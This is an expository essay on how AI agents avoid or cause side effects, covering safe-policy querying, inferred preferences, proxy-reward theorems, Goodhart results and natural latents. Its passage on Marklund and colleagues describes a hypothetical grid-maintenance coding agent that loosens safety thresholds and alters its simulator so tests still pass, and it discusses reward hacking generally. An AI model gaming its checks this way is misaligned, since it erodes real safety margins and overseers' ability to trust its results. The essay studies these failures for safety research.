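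This method can only improve on a safe plan that the robot already has. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers the case where the robot has none. The robot starts with an estimate of how likely each feature is to be free to change. It then asks the person about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists, in which case it stops and tells them.

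In the paper's example, two routes lead to the switch: one changes features 1 and 2, and the other changes features 1 and 3. Feature 1 has a 50% chance of being free to change, and the others have a 60% chance each. Starting with feature 1 takes 1.7 questions on average, because a "no" there rules out both routes. Starting with 2 or 3, which are more likely to get a "yes", takes 2.24. If feature 1 were 90% likely to be free and the others only 10% each, the robot should start with feature 2 and try to show quickly that no safe route exists. That takes 2.09 questions on average, compared with 2.71 when starting with feature 1.

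Zhang and colleagues built two approximate methods on this idea and ran 200 trials for each board size of 10, 12 and 14 carpets. Both methods came close to the fewest possible questions, which averaged roughly three or fewer. With 14 carpets, calculating the exact optimum took about 41 seconds per question, and the approximations took far less time. On a larger board with 40 carpets, the averages were roughly nine questions or fewer. These results are encouraging, but the people answering were simulated and never misunderstood a question, and every feature was the state of a carpet.

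### Inferring the limits from the state of the world

A robot might not need to ask people which changes are allowed, because it could infer this from how they have already arranged things. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that enters a room where a woman called Alice has been living and sees a fragile vase that is still intact. If Alice didn't care about the vase, she would probably have knocked it over by now, so the robot can infer that she probably wants it left unbroken.

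This evidence is stronger the more often Alice could have broken the vase. Suppose half of the convenient routes across the room go through the vase. If Alice didn't care about it, the vase would survive one crossing half the time, but ten crossings less than once in a thousand.

Their algorithm does this for every feature at once. It assumes that Alice usually picks actions that serve her preferences, though not always the best ones, and considers every course of events that could have led to the room's present state $s_0$:

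$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

Here $\tau$ is a possible past, and $\theta$ is a list of weights for how much Alice likes or dislikes each feature. The algorithm looks for the weights that make the present state most likely, starting from a mild assumption about which weights are plausible. The robot then maximises a weighted sum of these inferred preferences and the task reward.

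Shah and colleagues compared this approach with three others in five small gridworlds, one of which had two versions. One of the other approaches penalised any change to the features, and another penalised making other states harder to reach.

| Test | Task reward only | Penalty on changed features | Penalty on lost reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
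| Moving toy train in the way | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Apples to pick, no stated task | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Train needs a battery, and the reward includes this | Passes | Passes if the penalty is small | Passes if the penalty is small | Passes |
| Train needs a battery, but the reward omits this | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Vase far from Alice's usual path | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |

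In the toy train test, the robot penalised for changing features broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. The robot that inferred preferences gave no weight to the train's position, because it didn't help explain the state of the room. This robot also passed the battery test, which robots using either penalty failed. One battery was already missing and the train was running, which suggested to it that Alice wanted the train to run.

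The last test shows the main weakness. Alice had never had a reason to go near the far-away vase, so its survival was no evidence of whether she valued it, and the robot walked through it. When the robot did not know where Alice had started, it happened to avoid the vase, because some of the possible histories it considered would have taken her near it.

Even when Alice uses part of a room, its appearance may not show what she prefers. In the vase room, carpets look the same whether or not anyone has walked on them, so the robot can't tell from their appearance whether Alice avoids them. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes the opposite case, a carpet that would show wear if people walked on it. If that carpet is pristine, people must have walked around it on purpose, so the robot should avoid it too.

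All of this requires a complete model of how the room works and a list of features written by hand. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) removes much of this requirement by training neural networks to work backwards from the observed state and generate plausible pasts. In simulations of moving bodies, such as a running cheetah, the method learned to perform fairly well from a few observed states, and in some cases imitated a skill from just one. But this is evidence about learning how to move, and learning what to leave alone may be harder, because when someone avoids a thing, the sign is often that nothing happened to it.

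### Learning a penalty from feedback

People can also correct the agent after they have seen it work. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a system that starts with no knowledge of its side effects. It learns a penalty function from feedback on how bad they are, and keeps this penalty separate from the task reward. This leaves the tested part of the system unchanged, because rewriting the reward could make the agent worse at its task or introduce new risks.

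The agent then works out the best possible result on the task. Among all plans that fall short of that result by no more than a fixed allowance, called the slack, it chooses the one with the smallest side-effect penalty. Suppose a self-driving car's fastest route takes 20 minutes and splashes five pedestrians. Another takes 22 minutes and splashes one, and a third takes 26 minutes and splashes nobody. With a slack of 3 minutes, the car takes the 22-minute route.

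This is easier to set than $\lambda$, because a passenger can say how many extra minutes they would accept to keep a pedestrian dry. It also lets the car make the trip when every route has puddles, whereas the robot that follows a prohibition would refuse to set out. The disadvantage is that the rule puts the task first, so it would reject the 26-minute route even if the harm were a fatal collision. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore say that the method is unsuitable for safety-critical side effects.

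*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) adds a second approach, in which people change the surroundings instead of the agent. In one example, a robot dirties a rug by pushing a box over it. The owner could give feedback until the robot learns to go round, or could simply roll up the rug.

### The work people have to do

A whitelist needs examples of each kind of permitted change, and the number of kinds grows quickly. One commenter on TurnTrout's post gave the example of painting tiles. Red to blue, blue to red and red to yellow are separate transitions, so ten colours give 90 of them, and no set of videos is likely to contain them all. The map of similar objects is meant to cover the transitions the videos miss.

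The methods of Zhang and colleagues need only a few answers per task, but someone has to list the features first. Shah and colleagues' method needs no answers, but it does need a model of how the room works and how Alice behaves. Feedback can go on for as long as the agent keeps meeting new situations. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that it is expensive to collect and may be biased or arrive late.

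### Features nobody thought of

Zhang and colleagues use "unknown" only for a feature that is on the list but whose status the agent hasn't learned. If the list leaves out the cat, the robot won't ask about the cat, and its safety guarantee won't cover it. TurnTrout made this objection when a commenter asked how the two methods compared. He argued that his own agent works out for itself what counts as an effect, so an incomplete whitelist leads to missed opportunities rather than unsafe behaviour.

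That is true of a vase that no designer had in mind, as long as the agent recognises vases, but not of the data on the hard drive. TurnTrout hopes that in such cases most harms eventually affect some object the agent does recognise, as pollution does. This depends on the agent foreseeing those later effects.

Inferring preferences from the state of the world can miss a preference even when the relevant feature is on the list. People want oxygen in the air, for example, but they did nothing to put it there, so the algorithm would find no sign that they want it. Shah and colleagues, who give this example, consider the problem minor for household robots but possibly serious for more capable systems.

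Of these methods, feedback deals best with a feature that nobody listed. The agent may not need to perceive the damage if it can recognise the conditions that lead to it. But the feedback may come too late to protect the first person harmed. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. The makers learned of the problem only after they had sold the machines in Asia.

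### How far a "yes" reaches

When people allow a robot to change something, they usually have conditions in mind that they don't state. Zhang and colleagues give the examples of boxes that the robot may move only a short distance, and interior doors that it may leave open only while the outside doors are closed. Their main method ignores such conditions, so a "yes" to moving a box covers moving it anywhere. The robot could instead ask narrower questions, such as whether it may open a door if it closes it again before finishing. In the worst case, though, there would be as many combinations to consider as there are possible states of the world. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the more cautious rule, for instance always closing the door even when the person wouldn't mind it open.

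Whitelists have a harder version of this problem, because they are supposed to generalise. An agent that learns from a few examples that tiles may change from any colour to any other might conclude the same about traffic lights. TurnTrout conceded that he didn't see how to get reasonable generalisation here. A prohibition can also stop applying when the agent's categories change. If the whitelist doesn't allow a floor to become loose tiles, but the agent later comes to think of the floor as a collection of tiles, then prising one up no longer counts as a change of class.

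Inferred permissions are the least precise because nobody stated them. In the battery test, the algorithm concluded both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries, because the two explanations fit the state of the room almost equally well. This did no harm when the robot could only put batteries in the train, but a robot that could also throw them away would have a reason to do so. Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot might do better to tell Alice when its inferences conflict with her instructions and ask what she wants.

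## What happens to the variables left off the list?

Whether a robot harms a cat that nobody put on its list depends partly on what the robot could gain by harming it. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described a similar problem with pay in 1991. They showed that when a job has several parts, workers shift their effort towards the parts that are easy to measure. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) show that, under certain conditions, an AI agent will use up whatever its reward leaves out, until people would have been better off without the agent.

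### A world with limited resources

In the model, a state of the world $s$ is a list of $L$ numbers, one for each attribute that people value. The true value $U(s)$ rises whenever any attribute rises. A state is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute. Once $C$ reaches zero, one attribute can rise only if another falls, so resources are scarce. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

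The designers can include only some of the attributes in the reward. This incomplete reward, called a proxy, increases with each attribute it includes and doesn't depend on the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's only assumptions about how the agent works are that it changes the world gradually and eventually gets as close as possible to the highest reward.

They illustrate the model with a system that recommends posts to users. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The sum of the squares of these four can't exceed 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality. If the platform starts with high diversity and well-being, total value rises at first, levels off, and then falls below its starting point. The same happens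 if the designers reward any other pair.

### Why the agent drains what the reward ignores

Suppose the agent has settled in a state where one unmentioned attribute is still above its floor. Lowering that attribute slightly would free resources that the agent could use to raise a mentioned attribute and get more reward, so it hasn't reached the highest reward. Therefore, if the agent ever settles, every unmentioned attribute must be at its floor.

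That may not be a disaster, since the floors could be acceptable. The main theorem covers the cases where it is a disaster. For any level of value $u$, however low, if a condition on the set below holds and the floor of at least one unmentioned attribute is low enough, then optimising any fixed proxy eventually brings the true value down to $u$ or less.

$$\{\, s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u \,\}$$

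The condition is that, for every $u$, the set of possible states worth at least $u$ is compact, which here means that no attribute can grow or shrink without limit inside it. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad.

The proof repeats the earlier argument. The set of states worth $u$ or more is compact, so some state in it attains the set's highest reward. If the floor is low enough, the agent can start from that state, lower an unmentioned attribute and raise a mentioned one. The new state has more reward than any state in the set, so an agent that gets close enough to the maximum possible reward must end up in a state worth less than $u$.

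The condition fails if value is simply $a + b + c$ and the total can't exceed 10. The agent can then swap $b$ for $a$ forever without any loss. Usually, though, a tenth loaf of bread is worth less to someone than the first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell express this with an attribute's sensitivity, which is the value gained by raising it slightly, divided by the resources that takes:

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

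If each attribute contributes separately to value and to resource use, the theorem's condition holds when two things are true. Each attribute's sensitivity must fall towards zero as the attribute grows, and raising an attribute must always use a non-negligible amount of resources.

### Three attributes and ten units

The following example and its numbers are invented, not taken from the paper. Value is $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b} + \sqrt{c}$, where the attributes $a$, $b$ and $c$ can't fall below zero or total more than 10. The world starts at (2, 3, 3), which leaves two units unused. The best possible state has 3.33 of each and is worth 5.48.

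| Agent's reward | Must stay fixed | Final state | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | – | (2, 3, 3) | 4.88 |
| Only $a$ | Nothing | (10, 0, 0) | 3.16 |
| Only $a$ | $b$ | (7, 3, 0) | 4.38 |
| Only $a$ | $b$ and $c$ | (4, 3, 3) | 5.46 |

A partial list that protects $b$ is better than protecting nothing, but it still leaves people worse off than if they had never switched the agent on. The variable $c$ falls to zero whether or not $b$ is protected.

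The damage here is limited because the square roots can't fall below zero. If value were the sum of the logarithms instead, it would fall without limit as $b$ and $c$ approached zero, as in the main theorem.

### Keeping everything else fixed

One remedy is to require the agent to keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. The designers then use the true value as the reward, with those starting values filled in:

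$$\tilde{U}(s_{\mathcal{J}}) = U\big(s_{\mathcal{J}},\, s_{\mathcal{K}}^{(0)}\big)$$

Here $s_{\mathcal{J}}$ stands for the mentioned attributes and $s_{\mathcal{K}}^{(0)}$ for the starting values of the others. In every state the agent may enter, the reward equals the true value, so increasing the reward also increases the true value.

The designers don't have to know how much $b$ and $c$ matter, which makes this easier than writing a complete reward. But the agent has to hold every unmentioned attribute steady, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this is hard when the set of unmentioned attributes is large and unknown.

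The rule also blocks useful trades. Suppose the example starts at (2, 7, 1), which uses all ten units and is worth 5.06. An agent that may change only $a$ can't raise this value, although moving some of $b$ to $c$ would.

### Changing the reward along the way

The other remedy lets people intervene while the agent works, which goes further than asking them about features in advance. At regular intervals, a person looks at the state of the world and either keeps the reward, replaces it or switches the agent off.

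This doesn't help against the worst possible agent, which might destroy a huge amount of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in reward, so the only safe response would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which lowers an unmentioned attribute only when it needs the resources to increase its reward. The person should then reward the attributes with the highest sensitivity. As long as the world stays close to its current state, any gain in reward is also a gain in value, because resources move to where they do more good.

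In the example, $a$ starts with the highest sensitivity, 0.35 compared with 0.29 for $b$ and $c$. Once $a$ passes 3, $b$ and $c$ have higher sensitivity, so the person should reward them instead. A few more changes bring all three close to 3.33.

In Imbue's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT* (2021), an interview about the paper, Hadfield-Menell said that a proxy used this way gives "local directions of improvement" and doesn't have to define what people want in the long run. This works only if the agent changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and doesn't stop them from changing the reward. The person also has to know the sensitivity of every attribute, including those the designers couldn't put into the reward. That is a demanding requirement, though people often notice that something is going wrong before they can define it.

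Combining the remedies works better than using either alone. At each step, the person rewards only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the agent keeps the rest fixed. From (2, 7, 1), trading $b$ against $c$ gives (2, 4, 4), worth 5.41. Trading $a$ against $b$ then gives (3, 3, 4), worth 5.46. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best possible state, but this requires the assumptions of both remedies.

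### When attributes don't compete

The agent drains $b$ and $c$ only because it can turn them into $a$. If $a$ had its own limit of 10 and raising it used up none of $b$ or $c$, the agent would end at (10, 3, 3), worth 6.63. Spare resources shared by all three attributes only delay the loss. If the shared limit were 20, value would rise to 7.21 at (14, 3, 3) and then fall to 4.47 at (20, 0, 0), still below the starting value.

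The model assumes that every attribute competes with every other, which is too strong an assumption for most current machines. A cleaning robot can't turn a vase into clean floor, although it can save a few seconds by walking through one. I expect competition to increase with capability, because a more capable agent has more ways to sell, burn or build over things. The model also doesn't cover accidental harm to unlisted variables through causal routes that nobody measures.

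Work on a measured quality can also improve an unmeasured one. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, note that effort spent on reasoning may improve both the accuracy of an answer and its coherence. In their view, this reduces the neglect of unmeasured qualities but doesn't end it.

Wang and Huang's model applies Holmström and Milgrom's theory to an AI agent that divides limited effort among many qualities, only some of which its evaluators check. The agent puts part of its weight on the evaluation and the rest on what people value. Wang and Huang prove that unchecked qualities never get more effort than they would under the best allocation, and that total value is below the maximum possible.

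Falling short of the best outcome is much less bad than leaving people worse off than before. Suppose the agent in the three-attribute example gives half its weight to a reward of $\sqrt{a}$ and half to the true value. It ends near (6.7, 1.7, 1.7), which is worth 5.16, more than the starting point. People end up worse off only if the reward gets more than roughly 63% of the weight.

Wang and Huang also argue that evaluators will fall further behind as agents get more tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, and they assume that a fixed share of those pairs adds a new quality to check. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs, the proportion of qualities that evaluators cover shrinks towards zero. This argument depends almost entirely on the assumption about pairs. They suggest testing it by giving the same model more tools and measuring the qualities that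 nobody evaluates, but they report no such experiment.

### Stopping before the loss

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem also applies only if the agent keeps optimising. Suppose the agent in the original example uses the spare units first and then takes equally from $b$ and $c$. Value stays above its starting level until $a$ reaches about 7.8, so an agent that stopped at $a = 7$ would leave a value of 5.10. A ceiling on the reward, like the thousand paperclips in Armstrong's early proposal, removes the agent's incentive to continue but gives it no reason to spare $b$ and $c$.

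*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the true reward commonly rises and then falls as an agent optimises a proxy, and derives a rule for when to stop optimising. To use the rule, designers need a limit on how far the true reward could differ from the proxy. They stop before any true reward within that limit would begin to fall. Most of those rewards would have kept rising, so stopping then may sacrifice some true reward.

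How soon the loss comes also depends on how common extreme errors in the proxy are. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) classifies cases by what happens to the true goal among outcomes with increasingly high proxy scores. As *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises the pattern, further optimisation remains useful if extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors in the proxy. As extreme errors become more common, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful.

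In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a more general result in favour of limiting optimisation, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designers provide, some reward combined with some limit on optimisation does better than the best behaviour an agent could choose without knowing anything about its surroundings or people's preferences. This holds as long as the best uninformed behaviours differ at all in value. The law guarantees that a suitable limit exists but provides no method for finding it.

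### Would a complete list be enough?

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that harm is possible even when the reward includes every attribute. It follows a suggestion in *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) to also study proxies that respond to everything people value but in too simple a way. In the three-attribute example, a reward of $3a + b + c$ leads the agent to (10, 0, 0), the same outcome as if the designers had forgotten $b$ and $c$.

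The theorem concerns states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. If one of those states has a true value of $\eta$ or less, then maximizing some reward that rises with every attribute will bring the true value to $\eta$ or below. This shows that such rewards exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Driving the true value to its minimum also requires an unusual set of possible states.

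Errors in a reward do little damage if they are small in every state. If the reward is never more than 0.1 away from the true value, maximising it loses at most 0.2. Errors that are rare but large can do much more damage. Cross and colleagues prove that a reward can match human values closely in almost every state and still be highest in the worst one, though they don't consider their example natural.

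Marklund and colleagues ask how much information a safe reward would have to contain. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes use up the grid's safety margin, which the reward doesn't include.

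Designers could fix that problem, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many others to list. Their lower bound on the information designers would have to provide is roughly the bits needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes they would have to describe in case the agent can't reach the others. For the coding agent, the researchers suggest terabytes per outcome and perhaps millions or billions of outcomes.

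The main version of this bound assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second version groups outcomes that have the same value, but still assumes that one group's value reveals nothing about another's. Human preferences are more regular than that. Someone who learns that people dislike broken vases can guess that they dislike broken plates, so a safe reward might need far less information than the bound suggests.

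## When do a few understandable variables carry all the harm that matters?

Designers need far less information if the agent can hurt people only by changing a few things the designers know about. Suppose an AI runs a factory's wastewater plant, and it can poison the town downstream only by raising the concentration of solvent in the outflow pipe. The designers don't need to describe the town's children, fish and vegetable gardens, because the AI won't affect the town if it leaves the concentration as it would otherwise have been.

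This is called mediation, meaning that an action affects an outcome only through the chosen variables. Mediation is seldom perfect, since a valve might also leak solvent into the groundwater. No penalty will hold the concentration exactly steady, either. A usable condition therefore has to allow for a small effect that bypasses the chosen variables and a small change in the concentration.

### A bound on the change in harm

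The following bound isn't from the literature on impact measures, but it needs only basic probability. Let $P_0$ stand for probabilities in the baseline and $P_1$ for probabilities if the agent acts, and let $z$ be a possible combination of values for the chosen variables. Assume that the action shifts the distribution of $z$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation distance, so no event defined by those variables becomes more or less likely by more than $\varepsilon$. Assume also that, for any fixed $z$, the action changes the chance of harm by at most $\delta$. Then:

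$$\left| P_1(\text{harm}) - P_0(\text{harm}) \right| \le \varepsilon + \delta$$

To prove this, write each chance of harm as an average over $z$, then add and subtract $\sum_z P_1(z)\,P_0(\text{harm} \mid z)$:

$$P_1(\text{harm}) - P_0(\text{harm}) = \sum_z P_1(z)\left[P_1(\text{harm} \mid z) - P_0(\text{harm} \mid z)\right] + \sum_z \left[P_1(z) - P_0(z)\right] P_0(\text{harm} \mid z)$$

The sum on the left is an average of changes that all lie between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, so it lies in that range too. In the sum on the right, $P_0(\text{harm} \mid z)$ is between 0 and 1, so the sum is largest when harm is certain wherever the action makes $z$ more likely and impossible everywhere else. The sum then equals the total variation distance, which is at most $\varepsilon$. By the same reasoning, the sum can't fall below $-\varepsilon$.

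For the wastewater plant, suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and $\delta$ is 0.001. The AI can then change the chance of a poisoning by at most 0.011. If the chance was 2% without the AI, it is at most 3.1% with it. The actual change can come close to this limit. Suppose poisonings never happen in the baseline, and the AI has a 1% chance of raising the concentration to a lethal level. If it doesn't, the leaky valve still poisons the town one time in a thousand. The chance of harm is then $0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.001 = 0.01099$.

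An impact penalty pushes the agent towards a smaller $\varepsilon$ but does nothing about $\delta$, which depends on the variables the designers chose and on what else the agent can affect. Suppose an AI answers a bank's email and the chosen variable is the number of messages it sends. It sends 500 a day, as many as the staff would have sent, so $\varepsilon$ is 0. But every message asks the customer for a password. Given 500 messages, the chance of fraud has gone from almost 0 to almost 1, so $\delta$ is close to 1 and the bound rules out nothing. Adding the length of the messages and the time of day as variables wouldn't help, because the harm comes from the wording.

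Timing can make $\delta$ large even when all the harm passes through the chosen variable. Suppose a dam's staff open its floodgate whenever the river is low, which is half of all days. An AI takes over and opens the gate whenever the river is high, also half of all days. The chosen variable is whether the gate is open, and its distribution hasn't changed. But on a day with an open gate, the chance of a flood has gone from 0 to 1. The designers can fix this by treating the gate and the river level as a combined variable, since an open gate and a high river never occurred together in the baseline.

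### Information at a distance

The best general reason to expect a small $\delta$ comes from John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he argued that the things people care about, such as trees and windows, are abstractions, so a sound account of abstraction would also give a sound measure of impact.

In his account, a water bottle contains something like a mole of particles, or about 600 billion trillion, but someone across the room needs only six numbers to describe the bottle's position and orientation, and a few more for the lid. Noise wipes out nearly all other information about the particles before it reaches that person.

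For example, suppose the first player in the children's game of Telephone whispers either "fish" or "dish", and each listener mishears one as the other 10% of the time. The word is right about 55% of the time after ten whispers and 50.06% after thirty, hardly better than a coin toss. But if every player passes on the number of syllables perfectly, the last player still gets the right number.

Wentworth's Telephone Theorem generalises the game. Picture nested shells around an object, where anything inside a shell can affect the outside only through the shell. (Statisticians call such a boundary a Markov blanket.) Let $M_0$ be the state of the object and $M_n$ the state of the $n$th shell. The mutual information $I(M_0; M_n)$ measures how much the shell reveals about the object, and it can't increase from one shell to the next:

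$$I(M_0; M_{n+1}) \le I(M_0; M_n)$$

Since it can't fall below zero either, it has to settle at some level. The information that remains travels only in quantities that each shell passes on unchanged:

$$f_n(M_n) = f_{n+1}(M_{n+1}) \quad \text{with probability approaching 1}$$

In a sealed box of gas, with successive moments in place of shells, these quantities include the total energy and the number of molecules.

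Lawrence Chan wrote out a formal proof for *Natural Abstractions*, a critique of Wentworth's research that he published with Leon Lang and Erik Jenner. The theorem covers only the limit as the number of shells goes to infinity, but harm may occur only a few shells away. If each player mishears only 0.1% of the time, the word is still right 91% of the time after a hundred whispers.

The theorem also doesn't imply that the surviving summary is small. In the slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth presents the summary's small size as an empirical observation, and adds that something like it must often be true for science to work as it does.

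Filan, the interviewer, described a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth answered that the summary can differ by direction, because an entire episode survives only within one beam. People design messages to survive this way. His theory therefore gives no reason to think that the wording of the bank's emails will fade before it reaches the customers, and it suggests that the wording should have been the chosen variable.

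### Natural latents

A newer version of the theory doesn't need an infinite limit. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. They look for a latent $\Lambda$, a variable that nobody observes directly but that explains how the parts are related. A latent is natural if it satisfies both of these conditions:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\, P(X_2 \mid \Lambda) \qquad\qquad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

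The condition on the left, which they also call mediation, means that someone who knows $\Lambda$ learns nothing more about one part by seeing the other. The condition on the right, redundancy, means that either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$.

Temperature comes close to satisfying both conditions in a gas at equilibrium. Someone could work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and the molecules in distant chunks are otherwise unrelated. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* gives another example, the bias of a die. The bias is the smallest summary of a thousand rolls that keeps everything relevant to the next thousand, and it is the most information that someone could calculate from either thousand alone.

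Let $X_1$ be the agent's surroundings, $X_2$ a distant town and $\Lambda$ the chosen variable. Under the mediation condition, the details of $X_1$ have no further bearing on the town once $\Lambda$ is given, so $\delta$ is 0. This assumes the probabilities still hold once the agent starts acting.

Real latents satisfy the conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Their main theorem is that any latent $\Lambda$ that mediates comes close to determining any latent $\Lambda'$ that is redundant:

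$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

$H$ is the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains for someone who knows $\Lambda$, and the terms on the right are the errors in mediation and redundancy. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The side that comes up more often is nearly always the same in both batches, which gives a redundancy error of about 0.058 bits. The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. Someone who knows the bias therefore has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side comes up more often.

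Lindner and colleagues worry that an advanced system might come to represent the world differently, leaving its designers without control over the variables they chose. If the designers' variable is a natural latent, any system that makes the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, and has its own variable explaining the connection between them, has enough information to work out the designers' variable. Wentworth and Lorell prove that only natural latents have this guarantee, because the system could always use $X_1$ itself as its explanation.

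The guarantee holds in principle, but someone still has to find the variable inside the system. Many pairs of parts also have no natural latent. An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity always takes the same value in both parts, and the parts are independent once that value is fixed.

People also have to understand the variables. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that humans and many other kinds of mind converge on roughly the same concepts, and that these mostly match the summaries that survive over a distance. As evidence, he notes that babies learn a word such as "apple" from one or two examples, although there are astronomically many ways to sort images into apples and everything else. So babies must already have some idea of what sorts of things have names. Wentworth and Lorell add that neural networks seem to contain many concepts that humans recognise.

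Filan objected that people once counted whales as fish and later changed their minds. Wentworth replied that a whale is at the edge of both groups, and that the better grouping depends on whether someone is studying its genes or its shape. His reply gives some support to critics who say that abstractions depend on the observer. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post that disputes the hypothesis, overlaps heavily with an earlier post that made this argument. If the critics are right, a penalty based on one group of people's categories could miss harms that matter to another group.

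A penalty needs a variable that people can calculate from the state of the world, but a latent can contain random noise, so the theory also has to show that a comparable latent without noise exists. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that if an approximate natural latent with noise exists, so does a comparable one without it. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw in the proof. The announcement, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, now links to a new proof from August 2026, which Lorell produced with the help of language models and checked with the proof-verification program Lean.

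The new proof guarantees a noise-free latent whose total error is at most 1,771 times that of the original. Others soon lowered this factor to 96, and numerical tests suggest that the true value is around 2. If the original error is 0.001 bits, a factor of 1,771 allows an error of about 1.8 bits, more than the entire uncertainty of a yes-or-no question. A factor of 96 allows about 0.1 bits.

### When a simple model predicts interventions

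Natural latents concern what one part of the world reveals about another, but a penalty depends on what happens when an agent changes something. Research on causal abstraction studies when a high-level model gives the right answer to that question. In the setup of *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026), a map $\tau$ turns each detailed state of the world into a high-level state. A high-level intervention $\nu$, such as setting a room to 20 degrees, corresponds to a vast number of detailed interventions $\mu$, one for each arrangement of molecules with that temperature. The model is consistent if every one of them leads to the result it predicts:

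$$\tau\big(\text{world after } \mathrm{do}(\mu)\big) = \text{model after } \mathrm{do}(\nu)$$

Mapping a detailed model's states to high-level states doesn't ensure that the two models' predictions agree. The basic definition in *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) permits any map that covers all the high-level states, so the paper separately defines a measure of how far apart the predictions are.

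*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) illustrates an especially strict form of consistency with an example from Beckers and Halpern, in which the high-level model sorts voters into three groups. The choice of groups affects what a model can predict. Suppose an AI persuades 10,000 voters to switch parties, and the only high-level variable is the number who switch. That is enough to predict the change in the national vote, which is the same wherever the voters live, but not who wins. If the voters are scattered across safe districts, no seat changes hands, but if they live in a few marginal districts, the government may fall. A model that counted switches separately in safe and marginal districts would predict the winner much better.

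A high-level model can therefore be right for one question and wrong for another. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) describes how to build one that is consistent for every high-level question by reconstructing the details that the map discarded. In the election, that would mean assuming something about where the 10,000 voters live, and an AI that picks the voters itself can make that assumption false.

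Measures of a model's error can have the same weakness. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) combines the error over a range of environments and over interventions drawn from a probability distribution. Even an error of zero covers only interventions that the distribution can produce. If the distribution picks voters at random, it will almost never pick 10,000 from marginal districts, so that case hardly affects the average error.

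### Details that an agent steers

Noise hides details that nobody controls, but an agent can pick out a detail because it knows that something will amplify it. Suppose a keypad opens a dam when someone types the right six-digit code. The chosen variable is the number of keys pressed, and in the baseline a passer-by presses six keys at random. Learning which keys were pressed would give, on average, only about 0.00002 bits of information about whether the dam opens, so the number of keys is an almost perfect mediator by the standard of natural latents. But an AI that knows the code can open the dam by pressing six keys, so $\delta$ is 0.999999.

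The error in bits was tiny because it averages over what normally happens, and the right code normally comes up once in a million tries. Wentworth's own description of chaos in the AXRP interview leads to the same problem. Suppose a later bit is 1 if an odd number of a hundred earlier bits are 1. Someone who knows only 99 of the earlier bits can't predict the later one better than chance, but someone who knows all hundred can choose its value by flipping any one of them.

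One reply is that the code belongs in the summary and the number of keys was a poor choice of variable. Wentworth told AXRP that an agent can influence distant things only through the information that survives over a distance, and the code reaches the dam without error. The reply is correct, but it makes the summary much longer, because the summary would have to include every signal that some lock, computer or official might act on.

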